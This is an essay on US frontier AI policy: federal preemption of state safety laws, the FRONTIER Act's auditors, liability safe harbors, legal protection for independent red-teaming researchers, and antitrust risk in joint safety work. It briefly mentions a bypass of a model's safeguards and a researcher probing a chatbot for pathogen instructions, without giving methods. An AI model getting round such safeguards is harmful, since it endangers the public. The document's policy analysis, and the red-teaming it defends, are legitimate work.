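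The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea. Meta also set up political committees that year to support state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation, though it described SB 53 as a step in the right direction.

None of these positions includes a test like Anthropic's for when a federal law would be good enough to replace state laws. The positions are a year or more old, and all three companies have since accepted some outside scrutiny, through CAISI agreements or the September accord. The companies may now accept stronger federal rules in return for preemption than they would have in 2025.

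### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, and it later failed to make it into the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). That December, Trump signed an order telling federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't repeal them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

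A common complaint about the 2025 preemption attempts was that they offered nothing in exchange. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to answer that complaint with the Great American AI Act, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to hire a private auditor, licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance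 and judge whether the framework was adequate. CAISI would also evaluate AI systems, but the summary lists no duty for developers to submit a model to it before release.

In return, the draft would displace for three years from enactment any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, though that law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

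State laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive, but the distinction between development and deployment would be hard to apply to testing. If a state law banned the release of a model that had failed a biological test, a judge could decide that it regulated development, by focusing on the test, or deployment, by focusing on the release.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn today's floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Under a floor, states may demand more than federal law does. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts". Lehane called the draft a productive step with many provisions worthy of support. But industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls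 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It drops the role for CAISI and instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's requirements for developers increase with their size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit.

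*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO), a private evaluator that assesses them continuously. The IVO would have access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems, whereas Anthropic's proposal includes no direct right to see records. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

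The IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but it would not have to test each model before release. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees reliance on private specialists as the bill's strength. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

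In such a case, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, it would have made the order against Fable 5 harder to issue, though perhaps not impossible. An administration could cite another ground, such as foreign military intelligence, and still use its export powers.

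The bill meets Anthropic's condition for preemption only in part.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an outside evaluator | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Start of the duty | Six months after enactment | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with capacity |
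| Publication | The evaluator publishes its own review | The developer publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
| Power to stop a model | Optional, and tied to listed violations | The commerce secretary can act against an imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on emergencies and internal use, but weaker on who needs an evaluator, how soon the duty starts and how freely the evaluator can speak. By Anthropic's standard, Congress shouldn't preempt state law in exchange for this bill unless it improves the bill first.

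### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill's preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill defines auditing to include any demand that a developer give outsiders access to a model, its weights or its test results, so a state could not require its own external test even if the federal government had none.

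The word "new" in the preemption clause makes it unclear what happens to existing laws. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But a judge could easily decide that obligations states enacted before the bill passed aren't new, and then all three laws would survive and developers would have a fourth set of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws. "New" could also mean any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. Congress should say which it means, because companies and states would otherwise spend years in court over the question.

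The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model from state rules, though the bill's federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a startup trained a dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the bill would require nothing of it, and no state could require a safety test either. SB 53 uses the same threshold, so California would lose nothing at first. The gap would grow as training became more efficient, and the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

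States would keep some authority. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVO reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, California's attorney general might still be able to act over the missing biological tests, but under rules that Congress had written and the Commerce Department could weaken.

Laws that don't target AI developers would also survive. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what an exception for such laws covers. For example, a state might require an outside safety review of any product that gives expert advice on growing pathogens. The law wouldn't mention AI but would mainly affect AI developers, and nobody can be sure how a court would classify it.

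### The gap between repeal and replacement

The preemption clause would take effect on enactment and has no expiry date, but most of the federal system would start much later. The table assumes that the bill becomes law on 1 March 2027, that Commerce licenses the first IVO a year later, and that courts accept the sponsors' view of which state laws the bill preempts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The three state laws lose their force in the areas the clause covers. The emergency power becomes available |
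| 28 August 2027 | Rules on safety frameworks and IVO licences are due |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement would have begun |
| 1 March 2028 | Developers must publish federal safety frameworks. Commerce licenses the first IVO |
| 1 March 2029 | The largest developers must have retained an IVO |
| 1 September 2029 | The last of the first IVO reports is due |

For a year, no law would require a developer to follow its own safety framework. The first IVO reports could arrive two and a half years after the states lost their authority. Developers would probably keep their frameworks in the meantime, since they had them before any law required them. But they could weaken the frameworks without breaking the law, and a state attorney general who learned of it could do little.

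The gap could also be much longer, because the bill sets no date for the first licence. An administration that disliked outside scrutiny could write the licensing rules on time and then find every applicant unsuitable. The duty to retain an IVO would never begin, and states still couldn't fill the gap. OpenAI's plan to wait until CAISI is ready has the same weakness.

Even a willing administration might miss the bill's 180-day deadline for regulations. The LessWrong post points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, then gives it several sets of regulations to write in that time. The office would first need an Under Secretary, staff and money.

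The discussion draft handled this better in one respect, because its preemption would have lapsed after three years and states could then have regulated again if the federal system had failed to start. But the three years would have run from enactment, and much of that time might have passed before the auditors began work.

Congress avoided this problem in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which lets states regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. An AI law could similarly leave each state duty in force until the matching federal duty had begun. State audit requirements would end when the first federal assessments arrived, and state incident reporting when the federal reporting system opened. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that no one can settle in one step how to divide authority over AI between Washington and the states, which also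 favours a transfer in stages.

Developers would have to follow both sets of rules for a short time. That seems a small burden, since they already comply with the state laws.

### Prospects after the November elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires and would have to be reintroduced.

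They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the state patchwork to continue but think a federal standard is possible. President Trump can still veto a bill, and his administration wants light regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, sees the new Congress as a chance for a modest law that both sides can accept.

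Preemption without federal rules failed even under a Republican Congress, so it is very unlikely to pass now. The president would probably veto a strong testing mandate that left state law untouched. If anything passes, it will most likely exchange some federal duties for some preemption, as the FRONTIER Act does. The wording of that exchange therefore matters even though the bill is about to expire.

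### How much the state laws conflict

The main argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with different state rules. Roberts warned in 2025 that companies could face 50 different safety standards, reporting requirements and agencies. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also spoke of a "fifty-state patchwork" when he and his colleagues introduced the bill.

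States have three frontier safety laws so far, and they are quite compatible. A company that reports an incident to both California and New York within New York's shorter deadline satisfies both, so the rules overlap without conflicting. OpenAI's own blueprint says the three laws share common requirements, which is a good reason to think Congress could copy them but hardly shows that they are difficult to obey together. Lehane worries about the burden on startups, but the main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 781 bills that OpenAI counted in 2025 covered all kinds of AI, and most state bills never become law.

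The argument for federal preemption would be much stronger if states began deciding which models may be sold. Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer might find it nearly as hard to keep a model out of one state, so the strictest state could end up deciding for the whole country. Congress therefore has a better reason to take over the power to block releases than the power to require disclosure, which one state can use without affecting customers in another.

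Developers also argue that states can't do national security testing. This is true of classified tests, but none of the three state laws requires state officials to test a model. Illinois will require developers to hire private auditors, and a state could require outside testing in the same way without employing biologists itself. The argument supports reserving classified tests for the federal government, but not banning state audits or state rules that require a developer to let a private evaluator test its models.

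### One audit for several governments

Common standards would remove most of the duplication without taking authority away from anyone. If four governments each required a separate evaluation of five developers, evaluators would have to do 20 evaluations, but they would only have to do five if all four governments accepted the same report on each developer. Competent evaluators are scarce, and the lighter load would let them spend far longer on each model.

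Medical device makers already have such an arrangement. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan use one audit of a manufacturer's quality system. The auditor checks the manufacturer against the requirements of each country where it sells. Each regulator gets the report and decides for itself how to respond, so a poor audit can have different consequences in different countries.

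An AI version would take some work because the governments don't yet require the same thing. The Illinois audit will mainly check whether a developer followed its framework, while the EU code calls for outsiders to evaluate the model, so a report that covered only the first wouldn't satisfy the EU. The common standard would have to include everything that any participating government requires, with an extra section where one of them wants more. If it included only what they all require, it would be just a compliance audit, which developers would have a strong interest in bringing about.

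States could start giving credit for EU compliance without waiting for Congress. Illinois has until 2028 to decide what its auditors must do, and it could announce that it will accept an evaluation done under the EU code if the auditor also checks the developer's framework and gives the state the full report.

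## Legal protection in exchange for testing

Outside testing creates a written record of a model's faults, which victims of a later disaster could use against the developer in court. Some developers and legislators have therefore proposed making companies that accept scrutiny harder to sue. OpenAI asked for a version of this in 2025 but has since largely backed away, and Anthropic opposes the idea.

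### How victims could sue today

Suppose an attacker uses a model to make a pathogen, and the family of someone the pathogen killed sues the developer. Their most likely claim is negligence, the general rule that people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The family would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death.

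Causation would probably be the hardest thing for the family to prove. The developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded using textbooks, and that the attacker, not the developer, was responsible for the death. A careless company can still be liable when someone else commits the crime, but the family would usually have to show that the developer could have foreseen the crime.

A test report could supply much of that proof. If an evaluator warned the developer in March that its model gave real help with growing pathogens, and the developer released the model unchanged in April, the developer could hardly argue to a jury that nobody foresaw the danger. The jury might also award punitive damages.

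The family could also claim that the model was a defective product, in which case they might not have to prove carelessness. Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. A claim over a mass-casualty attack would be harder to win, because a criminal's act would be the direct cause of the harm.

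The new state laws on frontier AI would give the family little direct help. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue under it. The family would still have to rely on older claims such as negligence.

### Four degrees of protection

A legislature could protect the developer in this case in four ways, from strongest to weakest:

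- Full immunity: the family loses, however careless the developer was.
- A safe harbor: the family loses if the developer met certain conditions, such as holding a safety certificate. There are usually exceptions for intentional or reckless conduct.
- A presumption of reasonable care: the court assumes that the developer was careful until the family produces evidence that it wasn't.
- Compliance as evidence: the developer can show the jury that it passed an audit, and the family can argue that this wasn't enough.

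The strength of a presumption depends on the evidence needed to overcome it. The family has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption that any credible evidence can overcome changes little. If overcoming it required "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding legal standard, the presumption could be nearly as strong as a safe harbor.

Courts can generally treat compliance as evidence without a new law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, made this point in 2025 when they opposed a stronger protection. They said a company that met good independent standards could already argue that it had fulfilled its duty, and that meeting poor standards shouldn't protect a company from liability.

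### OpenAI's request in 2025

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, signed by Lehane (2025), proposed that companies work with the federal government on testing, with participation "purely voluntary and optional". Companies that took part would get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane called this "part of the incentive" in an interview quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

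OpenAI did not make clear how much protection it wanted. The only legislation it named was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed, and it may mainly have wanted to stop state officials from seeking penalties. But the word "including" in its request suggests that preemption was only part of what it wanted, and OpenAI also complained about uncertainty from "state-based liability regimes". Either way, a company would have received the protection for taking part, whatever the tests found.

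### California's SB 813

SB 813 was first drafted as a safe harbor, but the version that became law is a rule about evidence. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The standards would have been voluntary, but the Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, promised "certain legal protections" to developers that met them. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

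The defence would also have covered companies that merely used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued either the company or the software's developer.

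The committee also doubted that the certifiers would be strict. Certifiers would have competed for clients, which would have given them a reason to lower their standards, and each would have audited its own independence. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier but could not have changed a certifier's plans. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

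Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. This is a good argument for using private experts to write standards, but not for giving a company that follows them immunity when it is careless in some other way.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that only developers could use. A plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with evidence the court found contrary to it, so it might not have protected developers much.

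The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 drops the presumption as well. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the victims can point to the problems the auditor found. The law doesn't require audits. Auditors may charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

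OpenAI supported the final bill and a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared that separate Californian standards would make regulation more fragmented.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill to protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products at work. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, documents that describe the model and how it is meant to behave. The developer could redact the specification only to remove trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

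Particle.news's *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or finding a significant way the model fails. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a safe harbor because the protection it offers has conditions. Its official title begins "To establish immunity from civil liability", but Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

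Those conditions concern disclosure, not outside testing. A developer could therefore gain protection by accurately describing a fault that it did not plan to fix. The professional would remain responsible for using the AI carefully, but if a careful doctor relied on an AI error that no colleague would have caught, the patient might have nobody to sue. The AI Now Institute objects in *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* that such bills would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on the use of AI.

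The RISE Act would have little effect on the pathogen case, because the attacker would probably not be a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, so it will almost certainly expire when the current Congress ends in January.

### Illinois's SB 3444

SB 3444 would have protected developers only in the largest disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed to the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

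A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill did not cover smaller disasters. If such a developer's carelessness helped an attacker injure people, they could have sued it for negligence only if there were fewer than 100 of them.

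The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer with a similar safety protocol would have qualified if it accepted the EU's code of practice or signed an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about those already released. Qualifying didn't depend on what the agency found. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's similar framework, so a company that obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

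Victims could still have used a bad test result in court to argue that releasing the model afterwards was reckless, which gave developers a reason not to look too closely for faults. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, called the bar "very low" in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). She pointed out that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter in law when the activity is highly dangerous. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

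OpenAI backed SB 3444. A spokesperson told Wired in April 2026 that the company supported the bill's approach. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), she said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help to harmonise state and national standards, and that it had said nothing about the safe harbor.

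That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required publication only from developers that wanted the protection. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have done almost nothing, so there was little else in it to support. The bill never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no action after 22 May. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 instead.

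### Whether OpenAI changed its position

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls for liability rules that preserve accountability for severe harms and do "not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Anthropic goes further with a framework under which compliance with a federal regime would not in itself bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. A developer could still offer its compliance as evidence, as it can under California's new law.

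OpenAI's position has changed, though less than its wording might suggest. In 2025 it wanted liability protection in exchange for voluntary testing. By September 2026 it had disowned the Illinois safe harbor and supported two state bills that don't shield developers, one of which requires audits. These actions are better evidence of a change than a sentence in a policy paper.

But the word "blanket" means OpenAI could still support a narrower safe harbor without contradicting its blueprint. Lummis's bill is a safe harbor, and she said it was not "blanket." OpenAI could support a similar one, perhaps limited to certified models or to certain risks.

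The preemption that OpenAI still wants could also restore much of the protection, because negligence law is mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal ban on extra state requirements for medical devices also blocked many injury suits over FDA-approved devices. Anthropic's framework expressly preserves victims' claims, but OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify whether they would survive preemption. OpenAI could resolve this by asking Congress to preserve those claims expressly.

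In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi welcomes much of the blueprint but argues that preserving liability isn't enough. He doubts that even billion-dollar fines would work without a power to force compliance.

### A 1% chance of $10 billion

A calculation shows how each kind of protection affects a developer's incentives. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage for which a court would hold the developer liable. The developer's expected liability is $100 million (1% of $10 billion). Suppose also that spending $20 million to fix the fault behind this risk would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected liability to $10 million.

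Without any protection, the developer spends $20 million on the repair to save $90 million, a net gain of $70 million. The table compares this with three safe harbors, each of which removes all of the liability once the developer qualifies.

| How the developer earns protection | Expected liability if it leaves the fault | Expected liability if it fixes the fault | Net gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
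| No protection available | $100 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| By being tested | $0 | $0 | –$20 million |
| By passing, if the test catches the fault | $100 million | $0 | $80 million |
| By passing, if the test misses the fault | $0 | $0 | –$20 million |
| By acting on the findings, if the test catches the fault | $100 million | $0 | $80 million |

If testing alone earns legal protection, the threat of lawsuits no longer gives the developer a financial reason to fix the faults an evaluator finds. The developer might still fix them to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with regulators, but its legal position would be the same even if it ignored a detailed report of a fault. OpenAI's 2025 request had this weakness, and so did the testing agreements in SB 3444, apart from the bill's exception for recklessness.

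Legal protection for passing a test works well for faults the test catches, but fails when the developer discovers a fault afterwards, as happened with the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The original SB 813 reduced this problem by requiring the certificate to be valid at the time of the injury, so a certifier could withdraw protection from a model that turned out to be dangerous. A group of civil society organisations objected that developers would have kept their protection while a certifier decided whether to withdraw it.

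A pass would also be worth up to $100 million to this developer. That would give the developer a much stronger incentive to look for a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator with that reputation could charge higher fees.

If developers get legal protection only when they act on an evaluator's findings, they still have a reason to fix the faults the evaluator reports. To give them a reason to fix faults discovered later, the protection would also have to lapse whenever a developer learned of a serious fault and did nothing about it. Even then, developers would have little reason to search for faults that nobody else had noticed. Someone would also have to decide whether a repair was adequate, which is close to the question a jury already answers in a negligence case. Even the best-designed safe harbor might therefore give developers little protection that they don't have today.

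Weaker protections leave the developer more reason to fix the fault. In this example, the repair is worthwhile if it saves the developer more than $20 million in liability. Without any protection it would save $90 million, so the developer still has a reason to make it if victims can recover more than about 22% of their losses on average. A presumption that halved victims' chance of winning would leave a saving of $45 million, so the developer would still make the repair.

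That margin is smaller in practice, because victims are far from certain to win under current law. If they could expect to recover half their losses today, a presumption that halved their chances of winning would reduce that to 25%, barely enough to justify the repair.

### The case for the exchange

The best argument for legal protection is that it brings developers into a voluntary system and keeps them there. A company that would lose valuable protection by leaving its CAISI agreement would have a strong reason to stay, even if a test was going badly.

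This argument is much weaker once testing is compulsory, because the public would have no reason to give up the right to sue in exchange for the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's request made more sense in 2025, when the company proposed voluntary testing, than it would now that the company supports mandatory evaluations.

The other main argument, which also applies to compulsory testing, is that legal exposure discourages candor. A developer whose emails and test results may end up in court has a reason to ask fewer questions and write less down. Its lawyers may tell staff to discuss a worrying result by phone. The evaluator then sees fewer records of problems and learns less about the model.

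Hospitals have the same problem when they investigate medical errors. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the reports they prepare for patient safety organisations are generally confidential, and patients can't use them in lawsuits. Patients can still sue over the injury and use their ordinary medical records as evidence.

An AI law could similarly keep a developer's candid answers to an evaluator out of court while still allowing the test results as evidence. Victims would lose some evidence, and developers might try to hide damaging facts by putting them in the protected answers, so the rule would have to not protect any document that existed before the evaluator asked for it. This would still be a much smaller concession than a safe harbor, and it would directly target the problem of candor.

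Legal protection would also make liability more predictable. Nobody knows what a court would consider reasonable care in developing a frontier model, and juries could reach very different answers. A recognised test would give developers a target and might make insurance easier to buy. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care would provide some of this predictability, because courts would gradually learn which audits deserve weight.

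The most serious objection is that victims would lose the right to compensation under a bargain they had no part in, and would be left with the losses if the test was poor. When Congress largely shielded makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits in 1986, it also set up a compensation programme, now funded by a tax on each dose. SB 3444 had no such programme. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits could reasonably pay into one, and charging riskier developers more would preserve some of their incentive to be careful.

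### Safe harbors for outside researchers

"Safe harbor" can also mean a rule that protects independent researchers from AI developers. Such a rule would mostly make a developer's mistakes easier to discover, and it would not protect developers from victims' claims.

Suppose a graduate student tries to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, intending to report the weakness to the developer. The terms of service probably forbid the attempt. The developer could close the student's account or sue for breach of contract, and it might argue that the student had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Even if the developer would never do any of this, the student can't be sure beforehand.

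*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows their rules for reporting flaws. It also proposes that they protect such researchers from losing their accounts. A researcher who loses access can't finish the work or check whether a flaw has been fixed.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. But companies can still sue, and it is less clear whether the policy covers research on a model's dangerous answers rather than ordinary security flaws.

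OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals don't fill this gap because they cover only testers with official access to a model. A testing mandate could include a safe harbor for uninvited researchers with little downside, excluding people who steal data, harm users or publish dangerous instructions.

### Antitrust protection for joint safety work

Developers also want legal protection when they work together on safety. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that companies can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work does not need to wait for one.

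On 18 September 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed its work on a joint standards body, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

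Public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because executives with the same worries may reach the same view separately. Competitors can also lawfully lobby together for regulation, even if it would benefit them. A private promise to delay their next models would be much riskier for the companies, whatever their motive.

The antitrust risk for a standards body depends on what its members agree to do. Sharing a new jailbreak so that everyone can fix it hardly restricts competition, but setting a benchmark that decides which rivals need expensive tests could. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards organisation liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its safety code to discredit a competitor's boiler device. Aidan Gomez's cartel accusation raises a similar concern.

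Congress already gives some standards bodies partial protection. If they notify the authorities, they generally face only single damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and offer a way to appeal. A body controlled by three companies might not qualify. The protection also doesn't cover the companies that take part, so it would not be enough for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

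A waiver from the executive branch would have limits too. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could provide firm protection against a case like the subscribers'. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

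Sharing test methods and warnings carries little antitrust risk, so guidance is probably enough to cover it. A joint slowdown would need a statute because it would directly restrict what customers can buy. Congress could allow the companies to discuss specific dangers with a government official present, require them to keep records, and bar them from discussing prices or customers. It could also require public approval of any agreed delay, so that the companies couldn't use a safety exemption to protect themselves from competition.
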